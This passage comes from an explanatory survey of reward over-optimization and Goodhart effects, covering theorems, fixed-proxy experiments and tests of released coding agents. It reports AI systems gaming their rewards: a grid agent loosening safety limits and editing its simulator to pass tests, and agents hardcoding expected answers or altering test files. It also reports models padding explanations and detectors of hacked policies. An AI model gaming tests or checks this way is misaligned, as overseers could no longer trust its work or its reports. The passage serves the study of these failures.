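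In Majka and El-Mhamdi's other model, optimization produces a net loss. The true objective averages 1 and can't go below zero, and large errors are more likely the lower it is, as with a grader who is least reliable on the worst essays and occasionally gives one of them an enormous mark. As the threshold m rises, the average true objective among the selected candidates shrinks towards zero. If the error exceeds x with probability 1/x², the average is about 1/m². If the probability is 1/x³, a lighter tail, the average is about 1/m³. At a threshold of 100, the average is about one ten-thousandth in the first case and one millionth in the second.

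They conclude that lighter tails make things worse here, the opposite of what happens with independent errors. This is true at a given proxy score, but lighter tails also make high scores rarer. A score above 100 occurs once in a million candidates instead of once in ten thousand. If optimization pressure is measured by the number of candidates searched, keeping one candidate in a million leaves an average true objective of about one millionth with either error.

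In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case, stronger selection lowers the true objective without limit. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of the true objective, so by these usual measures it looks equally harmless everywhere. But its tail is thicker at some levels, which makes extreme errors more common there, and the highest scores come from the levels where the tail is thickest. If the tail keeps thickening as the true objective falls, stronger selection favors ever lower values of the true objective.

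In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) use results like these to argue that harmful over-optimization is the plausible default. They argue that proxies for general-purpose AI never match what developers intend, and that nobody can show that the mismatch has the narrow properties that make strong optimization safe. They call for a limit on optimization because nobody can tell in advance when it will become harmful. The theorems support the claim that safety isn't guaranteed, but they don't make harm the default, since the harmful cases also need special properties. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more cautious and says that the effect of optimizing a proxy depends on the measure, the feasible choices and the environment.

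To argue that harm is likely, we need a reason to expect the proxy to be most wrong where the true objective is low, and limited resources provide one.

### Values that the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the world as a list of attributes that people care about. People are better off when any attribute rises, but resources are limited, so past some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. The proxy objective covers only some of the attributes, so an optimizer can use resources taken from the others to raise the ones it covers.

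Their example is a system that recommends videos or posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true objective is the sum of these four attributes. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the four values can't add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are harder and more expensive to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers choose a proxy that includes only revenue and quality. Revenue and quality both start at 1, and diversity and well-being at 7, so the true objective starts at 16. As the system shifts attention towards revenue and quality, the true objective rises to its maximum of 20, when all four attributes equal 5. The proxy is then 10 and can still increase. When the proxy reaches its maximum, revenue and quality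 are both about 7.1, diversity and well-being are zero, and the true objective has fallen to 14.1, below its starting value.

The designers' choice of proxy was sensible at first. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the extra utility from devoting a little more of the shared resource to it. At the start, the sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and quality but only 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the proxy includes exactly the attributes that most need improving. Once all four reach 5, their sensitivities are equal. From then on the proxy favours the wrong attributes, without any new error, because the system has already made the gains for which the proxy was a good guide.

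Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove two main theorems about such proxies. If the process settles down, every ignored attribute ends at its lowest possible value. That alone need not be a disaster, since the lowest value may be tolerable. The stronger theorem says when the outcome must fall below any level one cares to name, whichever attributes the proxy includes and whatever method the optimizer uses. It has two conditions:

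- For any given level of utility, the set of feasible states that reach it must be compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, nobody can keep changing the world in one direction for ever without the result becoming either impossible or unacceptable.
- At least one ignored attribute must be able to fall far enough.

Diminishing returns are a common reason the first condition holds. As an attribute grows, each additional unit of resource spent on it adds less utility, until the gain no longer makes up for the utility lost from the other attributes.

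Neth's example of happiness and beauty, in which 2^x + 2^y can't exceed 20, fits these conditions if beauty has no lower limit. Happiness, the proxy, can then never reach 4.322. Raising it from 4.3197 to 4.3219 requires beauty to fall from −5 to −10, so a gain of about 0.002 in the proxy lowers the true objective by about 5. Plotted against the proxy score, the true objective drops steeply near this limit, even if the system moves at a steady pace. Someone watching only the score would see progress slow to almost nothing and might reasonably assume that little was changing.

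Real losses probably have a limit. The recommender as specified doesn't show unlimited losses, because its attributes are squared, so pushing diversity below zero would use up attention instead of freeing it. The theorem also assumes that every attribute competes for shared resources, that the proxy gives the ignored ones no weight, and that the optimizer never stops. Neth's counterexample, in which the proxy and the true objective have the same maximum, omits diminishing returns and sets a minimum for each attribute. Many things that people value have a natural minimum of zero. A finite loss can still be intolerable, for example when the ignored attribute is whether the passenger gets off the on-ramp.

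Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that three remedies work within their model, if returns diminish smoothly:

- *Leave the ignored attributes unchanged.* Every gain in a suitably chosen proxy is then a gain in the true objective. The difficulty is to protect a large set of things that nobody has listed.
- *Update the proxy regularly.* People name the attributes with the highest sensitivity, let the system make a small change, and then choose again. In the recommender, this would mean dropping revenue and quality from the proxy at around 5. The method guarantees improvement only if the system changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and never damages an ignored attribute without benefit to the proxy. Without that last assumption, the best worst-case policy is to switch the system off at once.
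- *Combine the two.* At each step the proxy covers only the most and the least sensitive attribute, and the system holds all the others fixed. This converges on the best possible state.

The methods that involve updating need people who can judge sensitivities correctly, even for things they find hard to measure. They also need a system that doesn't stop people from changing its goal, which Soares and Fallenstein's error-tolerant designs are meant to provide.

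### How much a safe proxy must contain

Regular updates keep a poor proxy from being optimized too far. If designers must choose the proxy in advance and can't update it, they need to get more of it right at the start. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to calculate how much more in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They consider *consequentialist* rewards, which depend only on the outcome and not on the actions that led to it.

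Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The *contemporary value* is the best average result of a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or of what the designers want. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network would fall over and stay there, which is useless but does little harm. The *primordial value* is the best average result when a highly capable system maximizes a reward function chosen with equally little knowledge. A superintelligent robot with a random goal might rearrange the world to suit it. Marklund and colleagues assume that the primordial value is much lower than the contemporary value, and they call a result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold set between the two. Depending on the threshold, this could include events far less severe than the end of civilization.

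In their example, a very capable coding agent maintains the software of an electricity grid. It is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which start when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits and then edits the simulator to keep passing the tests, and its changes are accepted because it is competent.

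The main theorem gives a lower bound on the information that a safe proxy must contain:

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · D(T‖B).

The left side is the number of bits of information that the proxy r̂ contains about the true reward r*. T is the safety threshold, and B is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities T and B. The *attainability* p is the probability that a capable system aiming for the single outcome that is easiest to bring about would succeed, averaged over the environments it might face. The bound grows as p shrinks because, when each outcome is likely to be out of reach, the proxy has to identify many acceptable alternatives.

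With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01,

D = 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.01) + 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.33 bits.

If attainability is one in a million, a safe proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes. That is a small file but a lot of human feedback. A choice between two answers supplies at most one bit, so designers using only such choices would need over two million of them. If attainability is one in a trillion, the bound rises to 290 gigabytes, and at one in a billion billion it is 290 million gigabytes. Whether designers can supply enough information therefore depends almost entirely on how small attainability is.

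Marklund and colleagues argue that the baseline is tiny. They define an outcome as a complete record of everything the coding agent will observe, including prompts, data and logs, and almost any particular record is impossible to bring about exactly. They suggest that describing one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of them. But the formula counts the bits needed to pick out a safe outcome, not those needed to write it down. With a baseline of 0.01, D is about two bits however long the records are. For D to reach a terabyte, the baseline would have to be about one in 2 to the power of 16 trillion. That is conceivable if most "outcomes" are random strings of data, but it assumes a very particular view of what designers have to specify.

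The theorem also assumes that rewards are independent, so that learning the value of one outcome tells you nothing about the value of any other. This is false for two futures that differ by a single log entry. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with equal rewards, where p becomes the chance of reaching any member of a group. One such group might be "the grid runs normally and nobody touches the safety limits". If a capable agent could achieve that in 90 percent of environments, the bound would fall to 2.6 bits, which is too low to be an obstacle.

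They reply that grouping is unlikely to help, but their argument covers the case where the members of a group are either all attainable or all unattainable, which makes the group no easier to reach than any one member. Broad groups are usually easier to reach than any one member, because an agent needs only one of the members to be attainable.

Even a bound of a few bits doesn't make a proxy safe, because the bound is only a minimum. Independence may also be more plausible for human values than for log entries, because people's views on electricity prices are a weak guide to their views on surveillance. It is an open question how many separate judgements of this kind a proxy needs, and the theorem gives a number only after someone has chosen the groups.

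Some of the other assumptions describe an idealized system more than a current one. The theorem assumes that the system knows its environment and finds the exact maximum of the proxy, that the designers never revise the proxy, and that which outcomes are attainable is unrelated to which are desirable. It also doesn't cover rewards that judge actions directly, such as a penalty for any edit to the simulator. Developers commonly stop training early and then freeze the model, and Marklund and colleagues note that such a model isn't explicitly optimizing an objective when people use it.

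### Goldilocks' law

A proxy with far too little information to be maximized safely can still be useful when optimized moderately. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' law. They start from a mix of the best uninformed policies and shift probability towards those with higher expected proxy scores by multiplying each policy's weight by e^(λ·score), where λ is the optimization pressure. At λ = 0 the mix is unchanged, and as λ grows the mix concentrates on the policy with the highest score.

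Under this law, however few bits the designers can supply, some proxy within that limit and some λ above zero give a better average result than any uninformed policy, provided the starting policies sometimes differ in true value. The proof uses a proxy made of a scaled-down copy of the true reward, η·r*, plus independent noise. When λ is close to zero, the average true value rises with λ at a rate of η times the average variance in true value among the starting policies, which is positive. The noise cancels out at first because it favours good and bad policies equally often.

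Suppose a system must choose between two plans, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. It starts by choosing at random, which gives an average value of 0.5. If it instead always chooses the plan that scores higher on a proxy equal to a tenth of the true value plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, it picks the better plan about 53 percent of the time. The average rises to 0.53, so fully optimizing even this very poor proxy does no harm here.

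The decline at high pressure follows from the information bound and its assumptions, not from Goldilocks' law. The law is only an existence result. Some poor proxies mislead from the first step, and the law gives no way to recognize a helpful one, predict the size of the gain or decide where to stop. In the recommender example, one can calculate that the best point is where all four attributes equal 5, but only because the true objective is written down. For a real system, someone has to find the peak by measuring the true objective, or a better but more expensive proxy for it, as the pressure rises.

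## What controlled experiments show when the flawed reward is held fixed

The true objective is hard to measure in a real product as optimization pressure rises, so experimenters usually choose one that a computer can calculate. They keep it out of training and train the system on a flawed proxy instead. They hold the proxy fixed while they enlarge the network, train for longer or search more candidates, then plot the proxy score and the true score on one graph.

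### Nine flawed rewards in four simulations

Pan and colleagues made the first systematic study of this kind. They looked for *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the proxy in a way that defeats the true objective. They used four simulations: road traffic with some automated cars; an epidemic in a population modelled on Austin, Texas; insulin treatment for a diabetic patient; and the Atari game Riverraid, in which a plane flies along a river and shoots at enemies. They wrote nine flawed proxies and trained networks of many sizes on each. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the smallest.

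| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true objective fall in larger networks? | Was the change abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
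| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

The second traffic flaw in the "yes" rows is the on-ramp case. Most cars in that simulation follow a standard model of human driving, in which they go as fast as they can and slow down when they get too close to the car in front. The network sets the acceleration of the automated cars, based on the position and speed of each one and its immediate neighbours.

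The switch from merging in small networks to waiting on the ramp in larger ones came abruptly at a certain size, where average speed rose quickly and the true objective dropped sharply. Pan and colleagues call this kind of sudden change at some level of capability a *phase transition*. Extending the trend from the smaller networks would not have predicted it. Even the smallest network could have waited on the ramp, since standing still takes no skill, so size presumably affected only whether training found that option.

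Pan and colleagues tested three other kinds of capability, each in one simulation. In Riverraid, longer training first raised the true objective and then lowered it. The proxy there undervalues smooth movement, and the table lists it as harmless, presumably because the table classifies proxies by the effect of network size. In the traffic simulation, finer control of acceleration lowered the true objective and left the proxy score about the same. In the epidemic simulation, more testing gave the network better information, and the true objective fell slightly with no clear change in the proxy.

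Two of the five bad results depend on whose values count as the true objective. The larger epidemic networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. They count as worse because the true objective included the political harm of restricting people before an outbreak is visible. The larger insulin networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. The true objective was the bill of a patient with little money, and at $0.32 a unit for insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit, the safer treatment cost more. Many patients would prefer it anyway. The traffic result doesn't depend on whose values count, since no driver wants to be stuck on an on-ramp.

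Where Pan and colleagues explain why a flawed reward did no harm, the explanation is simple. In Riverraid, the shooting penalty rewarded the plane for staying alive while firing as little as possible, and the true objective was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and collected points for passing checkpoints, so better flying raised both the proxy and the score. Even there, some networks found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting for as long as the simulator ran.

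A strong correlation between the proxy and the true objective gave only partial protection against reward hacking. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 runs of each network, once early in training and once at the highest proxy score. The most closely correlated pairs showed no hacking, but hacking occurred in other pairs with a clearly positive correlation. Only the on-ramp proxy, the study's best-known example, had a negative correlation, which made it the one a routine check was most likely to catch.

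### Detecting the bad policies

Because the true objective is often unavailable in practice, Pan and colleagues also tested whether a detector could recognize a bad policy without it. They gave each detector a *trusted policy*, usually a small network that people had checked and found acceptable. The detector runs the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compares how likely each policy is to take each possible action in that situation. The larger the difference, the more suspicious the unknown policy. The detectors differed in how they measured the difference (Jensen-Shannon divergence or Hellinger distance) and in whether they used its average or its range over a run.

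The next table gives the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would score 50 percent.

| Task | Bad policies | Average Jensen-Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging, lane changes or acceleration misweighted | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging, speed measured too narrowly | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
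| Merging, speed instead of commute time | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, misweighted | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost ignored | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector performed close to chance on at least one task, and the one that did best on the epidemic task was the weakest on three of the four traffic tasks. An engineer would need labelled examples of bad policies to choose a detector, but the detector is supposed to provide those labels.

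Pan and colleagues also report an F-1 score, which overstates how well the detectors work. It combines the share of flagged policies that are bad with the share of bad policies that get flagged. On the first task, all three detectors reached 0.824 at their best threshold, but flagging all ten policies would give the same score because seven of them were bad.

These were first attempts on small samples, and better detectors may exist. But any detector of this type measures how unusual a policy is, not how harmful, so it would also flag a much better policy. Pan and colleagues add that if developers train a system to avoid the detector's alarms, the system will also optimize against the detector's errors.

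### A reward model in place of people

For language models the true objective is usually what people think of the answers, and asking them thousands of times is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got around the expense by letting one reward model play the part of the people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which trained language models to follow instructions. The experiment had four steps:

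1. A language model wrote pairs of answers to many prompts.
2. The gold model chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs.
3. Smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, learned to predict those choices. These were the proxies.
4. Gao and colleagues optimized a language model against one proxy at a time, and the gold model scored the results.

They optimized in two ways, by best-of-n selection and by reinforcement learning. In both cases the gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score went on rising. They plotted the gold score R against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and fitted one formula for each method:

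R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n,

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The numbers α and β depend on the proxy. Roughly, α is the initial rate of gain and β is how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. Larger proxies produced a higher and later peak. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on the number of candidates, n, and equals log n − (n − 1)/n nats. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true reward is d(1 − 0.25d). These values were chosen for easy arithmetic, not measured in the experiment.

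| Candidates (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = 2, with about 150 candidates. It falls to zero at d = 4, with about 24 million, and beyond that the formula gives a net loss. The rise and fall are gradual. Ten candidates already give 83 percent of the maximum gain, and a search 400 times larger than the best one still gives two thirds of it. This curve is closer to the pump's slow decline than to the abrupt change on the highway.

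There is some reason to trust the formula up to 60,000 candidates, because Gao and colleagues chose its form after seeing data only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results of the larger search. Nobody has checked the last row of the table or anything comparable.

How gentle the decline is also depends on the optimizer. In the reinforcement learning formula, the true reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at d = e^(α/β), which is about 2.7 times as far. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly as the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in step with training. If both patterns held that far, a run only 2.7 times as long as the best one would lose everything it had gained, whereas the best-of-n example needs 160,000 times as many candidates. (The formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.)

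This comparison also shows that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing how much different methods optimize, because reinforcement learning needed a far larger divergence for the same gain. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

### Larger policies and KL penalties

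Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, each optimized against the same proxy. They expected the larger model to exploit the proxy faster, but both models peaked at almost the same KL divergence, a measure of distance from a model's starting behaviour, and the gap between proxy and gold score was almost the same. The larger model started with better answers and therefore gained less from optimization. Repeating the comparison with a much larger proxy gave similar results. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but the result counts against treating capability and optimization pressure as the same thing.

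Developers add a KL penalty to keep a model close to its starting point. A stronger penalty made training settle at a smaller divergence, but at any given divergence the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. In effect, the penalty stopped training early. It also raised the proxy score at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

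They also calculated that replacing the proxy during training, by collecting fresh comparisons k times at equal distances along the way, would raise the final true reward by β·d·log k if α and β stayed the same each time. This is an extrapolation from the fitted formula, not an experimental result, and it must fail for very large k.

Over-optimization also appears in some newer training methods that have no separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied three methods that adjust a language model directly on a fixed set of human preferences. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and used GPT-4's verdicts as the true objective. As KL divergence increased, quality again rose and then fell. Under loose limits on the divergence, the best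 summaries often came after only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model began to decline almost at once. The largest declined much less, and hardly at all with one of the methods.

The larger models did better in this study, but in these methods the language model also serves as its own implicit reward model, so a larger model probably has a better proxy too. That would agree with Gao and colleagues' result for larger proxies, but it would be little evidence about what happens when a larger optimizer faces the same flaw.

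### How much gain the preference data can support

A reward model can only be as good as the comparisons it learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how far it is worth optimizing against one that has learned from M comparisons. Their model treats the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If K is the allowed KL divergence and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt, the average gain can't exceed

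σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

Two limits apply to how much a policy can raise its average reward, and the smaller one determines the maximum gain. First, if rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a policy that stays within K nats of its starting point can't raise its average reward by more than σ√(2K). Second, M comparisons include at most 2M answers and provide no information about the rest. If a fraction p of the comparisons concern a given prompt, about 2pM of those answers are relevant to it, and the best of that many random draws is only about σ√(2 log(2pM)) above the average.

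Suppose there are 300,000 comparisons between pairs of answers, and one possible answer in a thousand suits a given prompt. Then about 600 of the compared answers are relevant, the natural log of 601 is 6.4, and the gain can't exceed about 3.6σ. A best-of-n search reaches a divergence of 6.4 nats at around 1,600 candidates. Only more data, not more searching, can raise the limit.

Aouad and colleagues tested the data half of the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on M comparisons, with M between 600 and 300,000, searched up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest average gold score at any search size. This peak grew roughly as the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, the square root explained 99.2 percent of the variation and plain log M explained 99.0 percent, while with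 noisy labels log M fitted slightly better. For the larger proxies with clean labels, the square root fitted significantly better. The slow rise matters more than the exact curve. If the gain follows the square root of log M, increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, raises it by only about 40 percent.

The theory predicts that the true reward levels off under harder optimization rather than declining. To show that their limit is attainable, Aouad and colleagues construct a case in which the proxy is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the data. Optimizing such an estimate harder never lowers the average true reward, because its errors cancel out on average even among the answers it rates highest. The decline in Gao and colleagues' curves must therefore come from proxies that rate some answers higher than their data justify. Aouad and colleagues leave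 human preferences and actual policy training to later work, and the gold scores they checked were somewhat skewed rather than normally distributed.

A simpler kind of search also levels off. A programmer might keep asking a model for code until a version passes the available tests. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) shows that wrong programs that pass the tests limit how accurate this method can be. Suppose that on some task, 30 percent of a model's programs are correct and pass, and 10 percent are wrong but pass. Then 75 percent of accepted programs are correct, whether the search allows ten attempts or ten thousand.

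### What a gold model can stand in for

A synthetic gold model makes it practical to measure thousands of points on the curve, and researchers know exactly which preferences the proxy was supposed to learn. The results are good evidence that imperfect learning alone can produce a peak followed by a decline. They can't establish where the peak lies for human judges, because "correct" in the experiment means whatever the gold model prefers.

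One of Gao and colleagues' own examples illustrates the problem. To the riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water, the best of ten answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 30,000 was a sentence describing a pothole as a structural weakness that lets water in, and the gold model gave it 0.55. Most people would say that the search had made the answer worse, but the gold score went up. (Single prompts are noisy, and the clean curves are averages over many.)

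Gold and proxy models may also share mistakes, since they have similar designs and the proxy learned from the gold model. An answer that both models score too highly counts as an improvement, so the experiment can miss some over-optimization. Gao and colleagues point out two other limitations. The people whose judgements a gold model imitates may choose answers that only appear to be what they want, and the language models in the study were too weak to manipulate their proxy deliberately.

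*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that looks like a success or a failure depending on the standard used to judge it. The rewards came from *rubrics*, lists of criteria for a good answer to each question, and a language model checked which criteria each answer met. The researchers compared this checker's judgments with those of a panel of three leading models that applied the same rubrics.

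With a weak checker, the training reward rose steeply while the panel's score levelled off. Among the medical criteria that the checker newly credited, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With a strong checker, the share rejected stayed between 15 and 21 percent, and the HealthBench score was still rising at the end.

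Mahmoud and colleagues also asked the panel's three judges to compare answers without the rubric. The judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of the medical prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4 percent when they didn't. Using the panel's rubric scores as the gold standard would therefore have made it look as if the strong checker had nearly solved the problem. Training had made the answers more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and under 9 percent to checking facts or avoiding faults. The judges are models, so human readers might disagree with them as well.

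Mahmoud and colleagues also found a sign of the peak that can be measured without an outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how probable those answers were for the model with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model absorbs the rubric's criteria. In all four main runs, it was smallest within 100 training steps of the panel's peak score, while the training reward was highest at or near the end of the run.

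*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoided judges by using a task where a program can calculate the true reward. In this task, access rules allow or block an action, such as a software agent's use of a tool, based on ten features of the situation. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so the program can list exactly which features were enough to settle each decision. A language model had to explain decisions by citing the features responsible, and the true reward was high if it cited those features and no others.

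One flawed proxy checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, and did not penalize unnecessary ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, and in one late example it cited eight features when three were enough. In the first run, the proxy reward was 0.94 out of 1, while the true reward fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Models trained on the true reward instead averaged 0.87. The true reward here does not depend on a gold model's judgments, so this is unusually clean evidence that training on a reward with a fixed flaw can lower the true reward.

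Several other flawed proxies did little or no harm. A checker with one access rule missing still produced models that scored 0.88 and 0.84, because its scores, though inaccurate, mostly ranked the explanations correctly. For the same amount of misranking, proxies that overrated explanations did about 2.3 times as much damage as proxies that underrated them. This fits the earlier argument that a search keeps the plans its score overrates.

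The damage was smaller when Arunkumar and colleagues ran the padding experiment ten more times with different software, models and settings. The models always ended below those trained on the true reward, but by 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 originally. Three of the ten differences were too small to rule out chance. Neither numerical precision nor the number of trainable parameters explained the discrepancy with the original result.

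### Larger models under the same flawed reward

In Pan and colleagues' simulations, larger networks did more harm under five of the nine proxies. But Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, found less reward hacking in larger models that take both images and text. They trained models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters to answer harmless questions about images and refuse dangerous ones. One reward depended only on whether the model answered or refused and on superficial features such as length and repetition. A much larger model, used as a judge, classified 42.6 percent of the smallest model's responses as reward hacking, then 33.2, 19.1 and 18.3 percent as size increased.

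The scoring rule may explain this. On a dangerous request, the model earned 3 points for refusing and lost 3 for answering. On a harmless one, it earned 1.5 for answering and lost 1.5 for refusing. Ignoring the small length terms, refusing scores higher on average whenever a request has more than a one-in-three chance of being dangerous. In the training set, 234 of 649 requests (36 percent) were dangerous, so a model that couldn't tell the two kinds apart would score best by refusing everything. A larger model can probably tell them apart more often, so it would score higher by answering the harmless ones.

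The reward did not measure answer quality, and the judge rated 54.9 percent of the 32-billion-parameter model's responses worse than its responses before reinforcement learning. When Yao and colleagues added credit for using words from a reference answer, the largest model's hacking rate fell to 11.9 percent and its average quality improved, although 26.4 percent of its responses still got worse. The judge came from the same family as the models it assessed, and people did not check its ratings on a large scale.

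Yao and colleagues trained models of different sizes on a deliberately terrible reward, which gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence and at most 1 for any other response. The effect of model size depended on the training algorithm. With RLOO, the average loss of quality grew with model size, and the share of harmless requests that got a worse response rose from 79.5 percent at 2 billion parameters to 86.1 percent at 8 billion. With DAPO, the hacking rate fell from 67.2 to 45.5 percent over the same range.

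Model size made almost no difference in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment with the weak checker. Models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters all started with about 39 percent of new credits wrong, and the figure rose by about 25 percentage points in each. In Arunkumar and colleagues' experiments, one direct comparison found a larger loss in a more competent model. When the model's explanations initially scored 0.67, training on the padding proxy lowered the score by 0.02, which could have been chance. After further preparation had raised the initial score to 0.76, the same training lowered it by 0.09, with nothing else changed. Arunkumar and colleagues trained no model above 4 billion parameters.

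These results don't necessarily conflict, because greater capability can have different effects under different flawed rewards. It can remove a mistake that the reward encouraged, such as refusing requests because the model has trouble recognizing which ones are dangerous. It can also give the model the skill to use a shortcut, or help training find one. Which effect is stronger depends on the flaw, so a trend across model sizes under one reward is weak evidence about the trend under another.

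The starting mix of behaviour also affects whether and when correctness falls. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a small experiment with a fixed, flawed checker in which acceptance rose in every case. Correctness fell from the start with one initial mix of answers, fell only later with another, and kept rising throughout the recorded period with a third. The rise in acceptance therefore could not be used to tell whether correctness was rising or falling.

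*SimHack* (2026) defines the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of a model's sampled attempts exploit the flaw in the reward. Models that hacked more at the start did not necessarily reach onset sooner, and the same starting model reached it at very different times under different training settings.

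## What tests and incidents show in released AI models

Comparing released models can show whether stronger ones hack their tasks more often than weaker ones. The results so far are mixed and depend heavily on the task and the developer. Unlike the fixed-proxy experiments, these comparisons can't isolate the effect of optimizing one fixed flawed reward harder, because two models that a company releases a year apart usually differ in size, training data and rewards.

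### Programming tests

Programmers routinely check code with automated tests, so the share of tests passed is a ready-made proxy for working software. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave 154 hard competition problems to AI agents, models that can run commands and edit files. Each agent worked in a folder containing the problem, most of the test cases and the script that ran them. It could cheat by writing the expected answers into its program or editing the tests. The researchers kept some tests back, had language models judge the solutions, and reviewed suspicious cases by hand.

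Clear cheating was rare on the 145 problems with sound tests. OpenAI's Codex wrote expected answers into its program on one problem, Anthropic's Claude Code on three and Google's Gemini CLI on none, though Gemini altered the test files once. The other nine problems had faulty tests that could reject a correct program. On those, Codex wrote in the answers four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini twice. Nine problems are a small sample, but every agent's rate was more than ten times higher on them.

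The measured rate of reward hacking also depends on which solutions count. Claude Code produced about 30 "heuristic solutions", such as a program that returns 0 for every large input because 0 is usually right. Gabor and colleagues call these misaligned but don't count them as reward hacking. Counting them would raise Claude Code's rate on the sound problems from 2 to 23 percent.

Gabor and colleagues then compared ten models under identical conditions. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, the hacking rate fell as capability rose, though this trend is based on about four models. Across all ten, the researchers found no significant change over time. Claude Sonnet 3.7 hacked most on the sound problems, but on the faulty ones OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked more than it did.

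*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 much larger tasks, from a file parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests of each feature on its own, but not the tests that combined those features. For a database, the visible tests covered selecting, joining and grouping records separately, while a hidden test might require all three in one query. Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as the visible pass rate minus the hidden one.

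Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests. The gap was smaller in models with higher scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, but even the strongest models had one. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in lines of code, though code size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

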